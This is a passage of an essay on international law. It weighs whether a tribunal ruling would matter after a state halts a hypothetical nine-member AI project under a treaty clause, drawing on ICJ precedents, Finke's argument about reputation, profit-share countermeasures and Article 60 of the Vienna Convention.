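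What states have done after judgment gives the sceptic some support. Greece lost in 2011, but North Macedonia joined NATO only in 2020, after the two governments had agreed on its name. India rejected the Indus award immediately. If the loser does not comply with an ICJ judgment, the winner can ask the UN Security Council to enforce it, but the United States vetoed such a resolution in 1986, after losing to Nicaragua. A British or American government that lost a case about a halt could also veto enforcement.

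Other losing states did change their conduct. The United States rewrote its shrimp rules within nine months. Japan partly complied by cancelling its Antarctic catch for the following season. In October 2015, it also tried to avoid another lawsuit by amending its standing declaration to exclude disputes about living resources of the sea. That December, it started a smaller programme with a quota of 333 minke whales.

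The rulings on shrimp and whales had an effect because the conduct was still going on and the state wanted to continue it lawfully. A single halt is more like Greece's objection in 2008, which had taken effect before the court ruled. The sceptic is therefore largely right about the original dispute. The declaration matters more for the next halt, since the same clause will still be in the treaty and eight other governments will have read the judgment.

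A ruling could also affect the loser's reputation. Finke argues that where states lack the technical means to stop one another, reputation would be the main reason for great powers to comply with an agreement limiting AI. Without a ruling, each side can keep to its own version of events. He notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as legitimate, and governments have disagreed about it since 2003. A judgment against the halting state would not end such a dispute, but it would make that state's version harder for third countries to accept.

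The most practical effect of a judgment is that the eight could then withhold benefits until the state pays what it owes. Before a judgment, they would take any countermeasure at the risk that their own reading of the law is wrong. Under MacAskill's draft, each member receives a share of the project's profits, so the others could withhold the losing state's share without acting on its territory. If the halt was a material breach, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention would also let the other parties, by unanimous agreement, suspend the treaty in their relations with that state.

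A late ruling can also favour the state that halted. If the tribunal upheld the halt, that state would owe nothing, and the other members would have less reason to doubt its next warning. Officials in all nine capitals would have an example of a lawful halt to follow.
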